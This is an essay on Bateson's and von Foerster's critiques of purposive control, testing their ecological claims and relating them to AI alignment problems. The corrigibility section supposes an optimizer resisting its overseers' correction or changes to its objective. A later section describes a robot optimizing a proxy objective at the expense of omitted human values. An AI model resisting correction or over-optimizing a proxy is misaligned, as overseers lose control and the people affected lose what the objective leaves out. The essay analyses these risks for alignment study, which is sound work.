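# Second-order cybernetics critiques of purposive control and their bearing on AI alignment

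## Cybernetics, purpose and the alignment problems in question

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. Its central idea is the feedback loop, a closed chain of causes in which a change comes back to affect its source. The field took shape in the 1940s, and within twenty-five years some of its early members were using this idea to criticize purposive control, a habit common to engineers, planners and politicians. Purposive control means acting on a system to bring a chosen variable to a chosen value, or to push it as far as possible. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson argued that people who do this in a system with many interconnected feedback loops tend to damage the conditions they depend on. The physicist Heinz von Foerster added that anyone who observes or steers a system is part of it and is responsible for the purposes they bring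 to it.

AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want of them, deals with purposive control by machines. Much of it concerns optimizers, systems that select actions by how highly they score on an objective. This is usually a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that leaves out some of what people want. The cyberneticians' critique therefore seems to apply, but some parts of it may add to what alignment researchers already know under other names, while others may not.

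### The governor and the thermostat

Without a governor, a steam engine speeds up when its load drops. The governor has two heavy balls on hinged arms, hung from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine runs faster, the balls swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it runs slower, the balls drop and the valve opens. Bateson (1972), in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, reduced the device to a circle of causes in which, at one link, more of one thing means less of the next. That link makes the feedback negative, meaning that it counteracts the change that triggered it. Without such a link, the feedback is positive and amplifies small changes.

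The governor keeps the speed constant by varying the fuel supply. Bateson took this to be an example of a general principle, homeostasis, in which a system keeps one variable within limits by changing others.

A thermostat does the same for a room. People usually say that the switch controls the heater. In *Second Order Cybernetics*, the cybernetician Glanville objects that the heater turns the switch off just as the switch turns the heater on, so the stability belongs to the whole circle. He is right about the heater and the switch, but he leaves out the dial that sets the target temperature.

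Suppose, to keep the mathematics easy, that the heater's output rises smoothly with the shortfall. Let T be the temperature of the room, S the setting on the dial and O the temperature outdoors. The heater warms the room at a rate g(S − T) and the walls leak heat at a rate k(T − O), which gives

dT/dt = g(S − T) − k(T − O).

The room settles where the two rates balance, at

T* = (gS + kO) / (g + k).

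With a strong heater and decent walls (g = 19k), a room ends up half a degree colder if the weather turns ten degrees colder, but nine and a half degrees colder if someone turns the dial down by ten degrees. The same loop cancels almost all of a disturbance and carries out almost all of a change of setting, then holds the new value as firmly as it held the old one. Someone who opens a window to cool the room, without knowing about the thermostat, will cool it very little and increase the heating bill.

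The model also describes what happens if the heater is wired backwards, so that it gives more heat as the room warms. In that case g is negative, and if its magnitude exceeds k, any small departure from balance grows exponentially until the heater reaches its limit. Cyberneticians call this runaway, meaning self-reinforcing growth that follows when a correcting loop fails or is removed.

The value that a self-regulating system seeks can change without a person resetting it. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early account of the field, notes that demands on the system may alter this value. During a fever, for example, the body keeps its temperature at 39 degrees through the same shivering and sweating that normally keep it at 37.

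### How purpose became respectable

Engineers had used governors for generations without drawing any philosophy from them. That changed with the war work of Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, who were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the predictor was not a success, but working on it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth then extended this idea to machines, animals and people.

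Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) considers only a thing's inputs and outputs. Behaviour counts as purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully. A clock does not, because its orderly movement has no final condition, and neither does a gun, because one can fire it at random.

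Rosenblueth and colleagues then reserved the old word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour in which a system uses its own error to correct its course. They classed a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful but without feedback, because it is too fast for any correction. This does not fit well with their statement elsewhere in the same paper that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Strictly, then, the paper equates teleology with feedback and treats purpose as a slightly broader category.

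Scientists of the time distrusted teleology because it seemed to need a cause later than its effect, as if a torpedo's future impact steered it towards the target. Feedback explains the steering without such a cause. The rudder moves in response to a present error, through signals that have already arrived, which is consistent with determinism. Rosenblueth and colleagues could therefore rehabilitate a concept they described as "rather discredited at present", and engineers could call a machine purposive without embarrassment.

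"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes how machines guided by feedback can go wrong. A device chasing a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly, and miss the light in ever wider swings. The paper compares this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, who lifts a glass of water and spills it as the hand shakes more and more on the way to the mouth. This is a tuning fault, which better damping fixes without changing the goal. Bateson later raised a different problem, that a loop can work exactly as designed and still do harm because somebody chose the wrong variable to hold steady, or held the right one without knowing what else would have to change.

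The wording of the 1943 definition also caused problems later. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal, but they never said who does the interpreting. They insisted that purpose in voluntary human action is a physiological fact. But a torpedo's goal depends on how an onlooker interprets its path, so in that case the definition already needs an observer.

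### The critics

Bateson recalled hearing Bigelow and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch talk excitedly about "feedback" at a Macy Foundation meeting in 1942, and recognising the concept that his anthropology had lacked. From 1946 to 1953 the foundation ran the conferences at which cybernetics became a field. McCulloch chaired them, and Bateson and his then wife, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, were members. Von Foerster came later as editor of the proceedings, a job he took partly to improve his English, according to *Second-order Cybernetics* (Scott, 2004).

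Bateson was not always sceptical about purpose. Sweeting (2025), in *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes*, quotes a 1944 letter in which Bateson planned a training programme for anthropologists, worked out its growth and staff ratios, and wanted "men of good will" to have its insights before worse people could use them. By the late 1960s he was also worried about people with good intentions.

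Bateson sets out the critique in two short texts. The first is "Conscious Purpose versus Nature", a lecture he gave in London at a congress of radical psychiatrists, activists and artists. A footnote in his collected essays dates it to August 1968, but the archive record in Villon Films' *Dialectics Of Liberation* gives 17 July 1967, which matches the date of the congress. The lecture was published in 1968, in *Dialectics of Liberation*. The second text is the position paper for "Effects of Conscious Purpose on Human Adaptation", a conference he chaired at Burg Wartenstein in Austria from 17 to 24 July 1968. In both, Bateson starts from three systems full of correcting loops (the person, the society and the ecosystem) and asks what happens when a mind that selects what it notices according to its purposes acts on them with modern technology.

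The London lecture and the position paper differ a good deal in tone. In London, Bateson told his audience that lack of systemic wisdom "is always punished", and retold the story of Eden with two planning apes in it. The position paper proceeds in numbered steps and hedges most of the important ones. Bateson wrote there that consciousness may well contain systematic distortions, that very little is known about the rules by which it selects, and that the matter requires investigation. The position paper is the better text for testing his claims. *Conscious Purpose in 2010* (Guddemi, 2010) holds that the warning received little attention over the next forty years, while developments in science, including ecological theory, made it sounder. The first claim is easier to believe than the second, which depends on what ecologists have found.

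The other line of criticism began in 1955, when Mead suggested at one of the founding meetings of a society for general systems theory that the members use their theory to decide what kind and size of society they wanted. By her account, they laughed. She tried again in 1967, at the first conference of the American Society for Cybernetics. In the closing passage of her talk, which the American Society for Cybernetics (2010) has reproduced, she asks how many members the society wants, how it will avoid growing steadily older, and whether it should plan to die in ten years. Mead left the talk untitled, so von Foerster, who was editing the proceedings and could not reach her in the field, called it "Cybernetics of Cybernetics". Sweeting observes that the name reflects his interests more than hers. Mead's proposal was practical and concerned an organization, while von Foerster's later work turned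 to observation and the individual mind.

Von Foerster reused the title *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* for a 1974 book, which drew the distinction that has organized the field since. First-order cybernetics is the study of observed systems, by an observer who treats himself as standing outside them. Second-order cybernetics is the study of observing systems, which include the observer who describes or steers them. A short paper with the same title (von Foerster, 1979) uses obscenity as an illustration. If Mr. X calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about Mr. X and very little about the painting. A first-order account of a thermostat explains how the loop holds 20 degrees. A second-order account also includes the person who wants 20 degrees, calls the box a controller, and lives in the room. The paper goes on to discuss who may set a purpose for whom.

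### What is second-order about the critique

The label "second-order" fits Bateson's argument badly. His two texts predate the distinction by some years, and most of their material is first-order: governors, steady states, runaway, an oak wood seen from outside. The position paper does use the phrase "second-order homeostasis", but for a chain of corrections that involves no observer. A system keeps one variable steady by changing a second and a third. Other loops govern those two, so further variables have to change as well.

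The second-order part is smaller but identifiable. Bateson described a planner who blames other people or himself when his plans fail, and still does not see that he is part of the system that went wrong. He also called the boundary we draw around an individual more or less arbitrary, and proposed treating person and environment as one system. Because of such passages, Glanville counts him as a precursor, the member of the early Macy group who intuitively came closest to second-order cybernetics. Scott goes further and finds the distinction between first- and second-order cybernetics implicit in the field's thinking from the outset, which the wording of 1943 supports.

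This affects how one can test the critique. Whether forests or fisheries correct themselves is an ordinary empirical question. Scott allows that first-order study can use the methods of natural science and look for hypotheses to falsify, though he wants it done within a second-order frame. A claim about the observer concerns what happens when the person measuring something also helps cause it. Evidence for the first kind of claim is not evidence for the second, so ecologists could confirm every feedback loop in Bateson's oak wood without strengthening or weakening von Foerster's point.

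### Three alignment problems

Corrigibility is the property of an AI system that accepts correction, modification and shutdown by its overseers. A corrigible system is like a learner driver who lets the instructor use the second brake pedal that driving-school cars often have. A learner who cares only about arriving on time has a reason to block that pedal, even without malice. A thermostat never poses this problem because its feedback loop does not detect that someone is changing its setting. A capable optimizer may foresee a change to its objective and have a reason to resist, since the change will usually count as a loss under its current objective.

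An impact measure penalizes an agent for how much its actions change the world, or change what can still be achieved in it. The agent then maximizes R − λD, where R is its score on the objective, D is the measured change and λ is the weight given to the penalty. A tenant's deposit works roughly this way. The landlord compares the flat at the end of the tenancy with the flat at the beginning and charges for the difference, so he doesn't have to list every way of ruining it. The hard part is choosing the comparison, because some wear would have happened with any tenant, and a scuffed wall matters less than a demolished one.

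Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they model and act on, and smaller than it. A chess player can treat the board as separate from himself, but a driver choosing a route at rush hour is part of the traffic he is trying to predict. If enough drivers reason as he does and take the side road, the side road jams. He also cannot hold a complete model of the city in his head, because his head is part of the city. Of the three problems, this one sounds most like von Foerster's, but similar wording is weak evidence that the older work helps with it.

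### The claims to test

Taken apart, the critique comes to nine claims, any of which could be true while others are false.

1. Living systems, from bodies to ecosystems, keep themselves steady through correcting loops, and disturbing those loops can start a runaway.
2. A controller with a purpose notices mainly what bears on that purpose, and so misses the loops its actions disturb.
3. Surroundings that adjust to a steady intervention come to depend on it, so that withdrawing it does harm.
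4. Holding some variables tightly uses up flexibility, Bateson's term for uncommitted potential for change, and a sound controller would protect that room to move.
5. Pushing one quantity as far as possible depletes the shared resources on which the quantity itself depends.
6. Control runs in both directions, so no part of a system can control the whole from one side.
7. Controllers tend to make people and systems more predictable, and something of value goes missing when they succeed.
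8. Whoever describes or steers a system is part of it, and an account that leaves the observer out will go wrong.
9. Something other than purposive control, such as art, love, religion or a rule of widening people's choices, can correct these faults.

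## Do living systems correct themselves?

Bateson started from the fact that a population doubles each generation if every pair of parents leaves four surviving young, and keeps doubling unless something stops it. He told his London audience that a species unable to produce more young than it had parents was already doomed. An oak wood therefore consists of perhaps 1,000 species that would each multiply unchecked if left alone, but competition and mutual dependence hold them in balance. Bateson credited the idea to Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin and compared it to the governor of a steam engine.

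In his 1968 position paper, Bateson extended this to organisms and societies. All three contain parts that would run away if uncorrected, such as populations, arms races and quarrels in which each side provokes the other, but governing loops typically keep those parts in check. Small disturbances cancel out. After a large one, some part may grow until something else stops it. If you kill the thrushes in a wood, other parts of the balance will run along exponential curves "to a new stopping place", which may be a bad one. Where only hunger limits a population, the survivors are half starved and may have overgrazed their food supply beyond recovery. Breathing is better regulated, because a fairly harmless rise in carbon dioxide makes us breathe long before oxygen runs short.

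The body's ability to correct itself is textbook physiology. The position paper offers much less evidence that societies do the same, since it lists arms races among runaway processes without identifying a feedback loop that stops them. Ecosystems matter most to the argument, and ecologists have spent fifty years studying what keeps them steady.

### Why many connections do not make a governor

*The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* recounts that most ecologists in the 1950s believed complexity makes ecosystems more stable. Robert MacArthur argued that a food web with more species and links gives energy more paths to travel. Charles Elton pointed out that models with one predator and one prey fluctuate conspicuously. This suggested that systems with more species would fluctuate less, though nobody had tested the idea.

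The challenge came from within cybernetics. In 1970 Gardner and Ross Ashby, the cybernetician from whom Bateson took much of his idea of flexibility, simulated randomly connected systems on a computer and found that adding connections could make them unstable. Two years later Robert May, a physicist turning to ecology, showed the same thing mathematically for large systems, as Thorne (2026) explains in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*

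Suppose that S species are at equilibrium and something disturbs them slightly. Let xᵢ be the departure of species i from its normal abundance. Each species would return to normal by itself at a rate of 1, but it also feels the others:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ.

Any given species affects another with probability C, the connectance. Where there is an effect, its strength aᵢⱼ is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each species therefore feels about SC others. Some push it up and some push it down, so their pushes partly cancel, and the total grows only as the square root of their number. Its typical size is σ√(SC). If this is smaller than the species' own pull back towards normal, disturbances die away. If it is larger, some combination of disturbances grows exponentially. For large S the system is therefore almost certainly stable when

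σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when the left side exceeds 1.

At a connectance of 0.1, σ has to stay below about 0.32 for 100 species, below 0.1 for the 1,000 species of Bateson's oak wood, and below about 0.03 for the 10,000 he gave a tropical forest. Every species in this model has a working governor, but the whole system can still run away. The model even suggests that removing species from a randomly wired wood would make it more stable, the opposite of what Bateson feared.

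May's model assumes that species interact at random, which nobody thinks is true of real oak woods, so it doesn't show that those woods are unstable. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) calls the model both a counterexample to the idea that complexity is enough to produce stability and a null model, a baseline for finding out what else stabilizes real ecosystems. May urged ecologists to look for the "devious strategies of nature" that keep these ecosystems going.

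### Which loops steady a food web

Predation is one such strategy. More prey means more predators, and more predators means fewer prey, so every predator–prey pair forms a loop with a single "more of this, less of that" link, as a governor does. Two species that help each other have no such link. Two that compete have a pair of them, which cancel out. More of one species means less of the other, which leaves more room for the first, so the loop amplifies a change. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, calculated how much this matters. With connectance at 0.1 and σ at half the strength of each species' self-limitation, random webs fail the stability test from 41 species upwards, webs that mix competition with mutual help fail from 15, and webs made only of predators and prey fail from 303.

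The advantage shrinks when the webs become more realistic. In simulations with the same settings, predator–prey webs could reach 314 species before their chance of stability fell below half if species ate each other at random, but only 149 when Allesina and Tang arranged the feeding links by a standard model of who eats whom.

Thorne gives a different way to see why predation helps. Take one prey species and one predator, with departures p and q from normal:

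dp/dt = −d₁p − cq, dq/dt = −d₂q + bp.

Here d₁ and d₂ are the strengths of self-limitation, c is the harm the predator does and b is the benefit it gets. Measure the disturbance by p² + q². Its rate of change is

2[−d₁p² − d₂q² + (b − c)pq].

If benefit and harm are equal, the last term is zero, however strongly the two species interact. Only a difference between benefit and harm can make a disturbance grow. Real predators waste much of what they kill, so b and c usually differ, but giving the two species different weights in the measure can often compensate. This always works with two species, but in a large web the same set of weights has to suit every pair at once, and it may not.

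Field data support the view that the arrangement of complexity matters more than its amount. Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, analysed 116 food webs from seas, lakes and land, and calculated how much self-limitation each would need to be stable. Neither the number of species nor the connectance was detectably related to the self-limitation needed, and May's combined measure accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation. When they replaced the real mixture of many weak interactions and a few strong ones with a normal distribution, the webs became much less stable, and May's negative relation between complexity and stability appeared, accounting for 64 per cent of the variation. Breaking the link between each predator's gain and its prey's loss also reduced stability.

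This is the best evidence for Bateson's premise in any of these studies, because it shows that real food webs have a stabilizing structure that random rearrangement destroys. It also appears to conflict with Allesina and Tang's calculation that weak links destabilize predator–prey webs if everything else stays equal. But they had also suggested that weak links and realistic structure might together stabilize a web, even if each destabilizes it alone.

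But this evidence is circular. Jacquet and colleagues took their interaction strengths from fisheries models that assume equilibrium, because they balance the flow of energy into and out of each group of species. Their results concern what would hold a food web at equilibrium if it were there, but can't establish that it is.

The amount of self-limitation required is surprisingly large. Barabás, Michalska-Smith and Allesina (2017), in *Self-regulation and the stability of large ecological networks*, asked how many species must slow their own growth as they become more abundant for a food web to be stable. In coarse food webs of 39 to 51 groups, at least half had to do so, and in detailed ones of 170 to 484 species, more than 90 per cent. Choosing the species carefully lowered the figures to 20 or 30 per cent in the coarse webs and about 80 per cent in the detailed ones. Limiting only the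 plants at the bottom and the predators at the top did not stabilize any of the large webs. Bateson attributed the balance of a wood to the dependencies between its species, but these results suggest that in detailed webs most species must also limit their own growth. This self-limitation may come from fighting or cannibalism, or from indirect effects such as a food source that recovers much faster than its consumer. Barabás and colleagues could not tell which. Their evidence that it exists is partly that ecosystems seem to persist, and Bateson reasoned in the same way.

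### Steady, or merely persistent

May's test checks whether a system returns to one fixed point after a small disturbance. *Fragmentation is a diversity ratchet* (2026) objects that this is the wrong question, and that the test also assumes the wrong pattern of connections between species. Predator and prey populations often rise and fall out of step for as long as they are observed. A wood where owl and vole numbers cycle for centuries has no steady state of the kind a thermostat maintains, but its ecosystem isn't collapsing.

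A correcting loop can also fail to correct because it responds too strongly. If a species breeds in separate generations and corrects a fraction s of any departure from its normal numbers, next year's departure is (1 − s) times this year's. At s = 0.5 the error halves, at s = 1 it disappears, and above s = 2 the population overshoots by more each time, like the 1943 machine that chased a light in ever wider swings. *Stability of complex communities* (2025) finds that in whole communities of such species, too, stronger self-regulation first stabilizes the system and later destabilizes it.

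In 1973 the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling broke further with the idea of a balance of nature. He distinguished stability, the tendency to return to an equilibrium, from resilience, the ability to absorb disturbance and keep the same basic relationships. His best-known example was the spruce budworm, a caterpillar in Canadian forests. The forest is unstable because budworm numbers explode and crash over decades, but it is very resilient because budworm, fir and spruce all persist. Holling also argued that many ecosystems have more than one stable state, and that managers who suppress the fluctuations may lose the resilience.

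A simple equation shows how several stable states change Bateson's premise. Some animals need company to find mates or defend themselves, so their numbers fall if there are too few of them. One can write

dN/dt = rN(N/A − 1)(1 − N/K),

where N is the population, K is the level at which it settles and A is the minimum it needs. With K = 1,000 and A = 200, a disaster that kills 700 animals leaves 300, and the population recovers. A disaster that kills 850 leaves 150, and it dies out. Near 1,000 this population corrects itself as well as any thermostat, and it would pass a test like May's. A researcher who tested it with small disturbances would learn nothing about where the edge was.

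The thrush example fits this better than the "balanced" wood does, because Bateson expected a slide to a new stopping place and not necessarily a collapse. He was wrong that "any monkeying with the system" is likely to disrupt the equilibrium. Whether it does depends on which part someone disturbs, how hard, and how close that part already is to a threshold. The word "stable" also needs a qualifier. *Multistability and regime shifts in microbial communities* distinguishes steadiness when the nutrient supply fluctuates, resistance to invading species, and recovery from small random changes in population sizes. A natural community may have any of these without the others.

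### Do animals limit themselves for the group?

Bateson held that the controls of biological systems must respond to variables that are "not in themselves harmful", as breathing responds to carbon dioxide. For animal populations, he cited the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, who argued in 1962 that many animals keep their numbers below what the food supply would support. Wynne-Edwards thought that territories, pecking orders and mass displays let animals gauge how crowded they are and breed less when there are too many. He argued that natural selection would favour this restraint because groups that practised it would outlast those that exhausted their food.

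David Lack, John Maynard Smith and George Williams attacked this idea in the mid-1960s, so the dispute was well under way when Bateson wrote. Their main objection was that unrestrained animals would outbreed restrained ones within a group. Suppose that one animal in a thousand ignores the crowding and leaves 10 per cent more offspring than the rest, and that its offspring inherit the habit. The ratio of unrestrained to restrained animals then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, and the unrestrained become a majority in just over seventy generations. Restraint can survive only if groups that lose it die out and restrained groups replace them quickly enough to offset this, with little migration between groups. Theorists have since found conditions under which selection between groups works, but few biologists now think that it explains population limits in general.

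Lack also had a simpler explanation for much of the evidence. Birds that lay fewer eggs than they could may raise more young, because they can feed them all. An animal that defends a territory benefits from it, and as a side effect the number of territories limits the population. This limit is the kind of brake that Barabás and colleagues found necessary, and it doesn't require animals to act for the good of the group.

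The objection weakens the premise more than May's mathematics does, because it removes the reason to expect ecosystems to resemble bodies. The cells of a body share nearly all their genes and live or die together, so selection could shape an early warning that protects the whole animal, but no comparable process selects oak woods. Some populations have early, harmless checks on their growth, and others don't. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, where nothing hunted them. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had stripped the lichen they ate in winter. Three years later, after one severe winter, the biologist David Klein counted 42.

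### DDT and the other forecasts

In March 1970 Bateson told a committee of the Hawaii State Senate the history of the insecticide DDT as a warning against treating symptoms. Much of his account was right. Farmers and health services had adopted DDT to protect crops and stop malaria. By 1950 scientists knew it was seriously toxic to many other animals. Meanwhile, industry had invested heavily in it, the target insects were becoming immune, and it was killing the animals that normally ate those insects. Bateson also said the world was addicted to DDT.

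The immunity was real and has lasted. Resistant houseflies appeared in the 1940s, within a few years of the first widespread use of DDT. Of 88 countries that sent the World Health Organization data for 2010 to 2020, 78 had found malaria mosquitoes resistant to at least one class of insecticide. Here a living system did correct for a disturbance, by natural selection, at the expense of the people who caused it. Growers also saw pests return in greater numbers after spraying. In a case very close to the story of the thrushes, DDT killed the ladybirds that had kept a scale insect in check in California's citrus groves for half a century, and the scale insect broke out again.

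The forecast drawn from this history was wrong. Bateson called it reasonably certain that all fish-eating birds were "doomed", along with land birds of prey and the birds that had eaten insect pests. In 1963 the US Fish and Wildlife Service knew of 417 nesting pairs of bald eagles, which live largely on fish, in the lower 48 states. It estimated about 71,400 pairs for 2019. The later survey used different methods and caught nests that the earlier count would have missed, but that cannot explain a 170-fold increase. Ospreys, brown pelicans and peregrine falcons also recovered. DDT had harmed these birds mainly by thinning their eggshells, so that eggs broke in the nest. Adults that survived could raise young again once the chemical became scarcer. Insect-eating birds have fared worse. Since 1970 North America has lost about a third of the birds that catch insects in flight, but insect-eating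 birds are not extinct, and DDT is not thought to be the main cause of their decline.

Bateson's argument for "doomed" was that DDT had already reached the penguins of Antarctica, and he expected it to keep circulating for twenty years after any ban. His forecast is therefore hard to defend as a warning that worked, even though the United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. The recovery also counts against the general lesson of his testimony to the senators, that ad hoc measures leave the deeper causes of trouble uncorrected and usually let them grow. The ban was an ad hoc measure that prohibited one chemical without changing anybody's view of man and nature, yet together with captive breeding and legal protection it brought the birds back.

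His other dated forecasts did no better, although he hedged several of them.

| Date | What Bateson expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Possibly a world famine in the immediate future | Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, but none worldwide |
| 1969 | Perhaps an even chance of avoiding, for twenty years, anything worse than the destruction of a nation or group of nations | The world avoided it |
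| January 1970 | Perhaps twenty or thirty years before the old ways of thinking destroy us | Thirty years passed without it |
| March 1970 | Carnivorous fish probably soon unfit to eat because of DDT, and possibly extinct | Not in general |
| March 1970 | DDT still circulating twenty years after a complete halt | Correct; residues have lasted longer |

No single outcome can refute a forecast of even odds, and a "possibility" of famine is even harder to score. Bateson corrected the forecast about fish in a 1971 footnote, writing that mercury would probably be the poison instead. Health agencies now advise pregnant women not to eat shark or swordfish because of their mercury content. The famine forecast failed for a reason that bears on his premise. World population has more than doubled since 1970, from 3.7 billion to over 8 billion, but food supply per person has also risen, largely because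 plant breeders and farmers set out to raise yields. Bateson had treated population as a runaway process that would meet a harmful limit. Birth rates then fell over most of the world, mostly without famine. This is the sort of harmless brake he thought our civilization had lost.

Correcting loops may still exist despite these failures, but the failures show that believing in such loops was not enough to predict which disturbances would spread and which would fade.

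### The creature that wins

The same testimony contains the most quoted form of the critique: "The creature that wins against its environment destroys itself." On one reading, this is true by definition. If an animal's environment is whatever it needs to live, and winning means ruining that environment, then an animal that wins dies. Bateson came close to this reading when he said that an organism that destroys its environment has destroyed itself. Read this way, the sentence is a useful reminder, but no observation could count against it, and it doesn't help identify which acts are dangerous.

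The other reading is empirical. In a lecture of January 1970, Bateson said the last hundred years had shown that organisms which choose their moves to ensure their own survival end up with a ruined environment. Testing this claim requires defining winning without mentioning its result. A species could be said to win when it reshapes its surroundings to suit itself and displaces its rivals, and to destroy itself when those changes cause its own numbers to collapse within a stated time. A species that wins and then flourishes for millions of years is a counterexample.

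Many organisms have remade their environments and survived. In the position paper, Bateson lists some animals and plants that build their own environments, such as nesting bees and birds, dense conifer forests and fungal colonies. He noted that evolution then tends towards ecosystems that sustain only the dominant species, its partners and its parasites, but he did not say that they then die. Ants have farmed fungus in gardens they make themselves for some fifty million years. More than two billion years ago cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them, and they are still abundant. The reindeer of St Matthew Island, by contrast, died out. As a human example of growing instability, Bateson cited the deforestation of Europe, but Europeans cleared most of their forests and became more numerous.

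The sentence is therefore false as a universal law. It could still be true that species that reshape their surroundings collapse more often than similar species that don't, and biologists could test this weaker claim by comparing related lineages. The comparison is harder for humans because there is only one industrial civilization, and it still exists.

Bateson also drew the theoretical conclusion that Darwin had chosen the wrong unit of survival, and that the right one is the organism plus its environment. If "survival" means staying alive, this is true in the same way as the first reading of his sentence. But he was talking about natural selection, which requires units that vary, reproduce and pass on their differences. A beaver meets these conditions, but a beaver together with its pond meets them only in part, when the young inherit the pond. Most organisms share their surroundings with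 many other species. An individual that damages those surroundings a little may leave more offspring than its neighbours even though the damage harms them all, and natural selection does nothing to prevent this.

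## How a purpose limits what a controller notices

Unlike natural selection, people can look ahead, yet they still damage the environment they share. Bateson's explanation is that a purpose narrows what a person notices. His position paper contrasts evolution, in which nothing an animal learns can reach its genes, with culture and individual learning, in which people adapt through what they are conscious of. He thought consciousness gave them only part of the information they needed and probably distorted it.

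### From attention to "arcs of circuits"

Paragraphs 9 to 14 of the position paper contain the argument. Slightly rearranged, it runs:

1. Conscious thought affects what people do.
2. What reaches consciousness is a small, non-random selection of what goes on in the mind.
3. So people's conscious picture of themselves and the world is wrong in systematic ways, which distorts how they adapt.
4. Purpose does much of the selecting.
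5. A purposive plan is a chain: D is desirable, B leads to C, C leads to D, so do B.
6. Minds, societies and ecosystems consist largely of loops.
7. So a person with a purpose sees only pieces of loops, tries to change one variable without understanding the network around it, and misjudges the effects.

Bateson argued for two of these steps, the claim that the conscious picture is systematically wrong and the final conclusion. He assumed the rest, mostly with hedges, writing that we "believe" consciousness affects action, that its contents are "surely" no random sample, and that purpose "appears" to be involved in selecting them. He added that purpose and attention still needed defining. The claim about loops comes from the paper's opening paragraphs, and it holds better for bodies than for oak woods.

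Bateson's London lecture gives some support to the idea that purpose selects what a person notices. He told his audience that he was noticing who was attending and who understood because he wanted them to hear him, and that the impression he formed might be a myth or might be quite correct. He also argued that no mind can be conscious of everything that happens in it. This limit means that consciousness contains only a small sample of the mind's activity, but that sample could still be representative.

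A skewed sample doesn't necessarily produce a skewed picture. A pollster who reaches too many pensioners can correct her results if she knows what share of the population they are. So the argument works only if people don't know how their own attention selects what they notice. Bateson said in London that the principles of selection are often inaccessible to consciousness, which would supply this premise, but he left it out of the position paper.

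The premise that purpose makes people see causal chains rather than loops is the least secure. Having a purpose can also make people look for loops. Wiener and Bigelow came to study feedback while working on how to shoot down aircraft, and an engineer who wants an engine to run steadily has to study its governor. Purpose draws attention to whatever the planner thinks will affect the goal, including any loop the planner knows would defeat the plan.

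A plan can go wrong in two ways. The planner may not know about a feedback loop that defeats the plan, as happened with DDT and California's ladybirds. Or the plan may succeed but harm something outside its purpose, as DDT harmed bald eagles.

### Does it have to be consciousness?

Neither mistake requires consciousness. If a fisheries agency sets its cod quota with a spreadsheet that has no column for the small fish that cod eat, the quota will go wrong in the way Bateson described, even though the spreadsheet isn't conscious. The position paper itself applies the argument to companies and political parties, which Bateson insisted are not persons. He wrote that a director who enters the boardroom is expected to think only about the company's purposes.

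Unconscious knowledge has blind spots too. In an essay on art, Bateson suggested that minds turn whatever stays true into habit, to save attention for what changes. A lion does not need to consider whether zebras are prey, only how to catch a particular one. But Bateson noted that the animal can no longer easily examine what it has turned into habit. A habit formed in one environment may therefore mislead the animal in another, even without any conscious purpose.

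Bateson's argument is stronger if "consciousness" is replaced with "the model a controller plans with". It then covers firms and AI systems as well as people, and it no longer depends on how minds select what they are aware of. Bateson had a reason to keep the original word, since he believed that art and dreams give access to parts of the mind that do grasp causal loops. That belief matters for his remedies, but his diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

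### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

The closest formal result concerns plans that succeed but harm something else. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only J of them, where J < L. The human always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes share a common limit, such as money, time or space, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps raising its score until it can go no higher, or forever if the score has no upper limit.

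Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute the objective omits ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could reduce it a little and use the room this frees to raise one the objective includes. That would increase the robot's score, so the process would not yet have settled.

For an example, let the true value of a situation be

V = ln a + ln b, with a + b = 10,

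and let the robot's reward be a alone. Each extra unit of a adds about 1/a to the true value and costs about 1/b, so the exchange is worth making while a is smaller than b and harmful afterwards.

| a (rewarded) | b (omitted) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

The reward rises all the way down the table. Someone who watched only a would see steady progress and no sign that the true value starts to fall once a passes 5. How much harm follows depends on how low b can go. If b cannot go below 3, the robot stops at a = 7 with a true value of 3.04, which is better than where it started. If b can approach zero, there is no limit to the loss.

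Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the general condition for unlimited loss. Optimizing any incomplete objective will eventually reduce value for the human to or below any given level, however low, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds if and only if, for each level of value, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or unpleasant. Diminishing returns typically ensure this. In the paper's example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these they reward, the system eventually does more harm than good.

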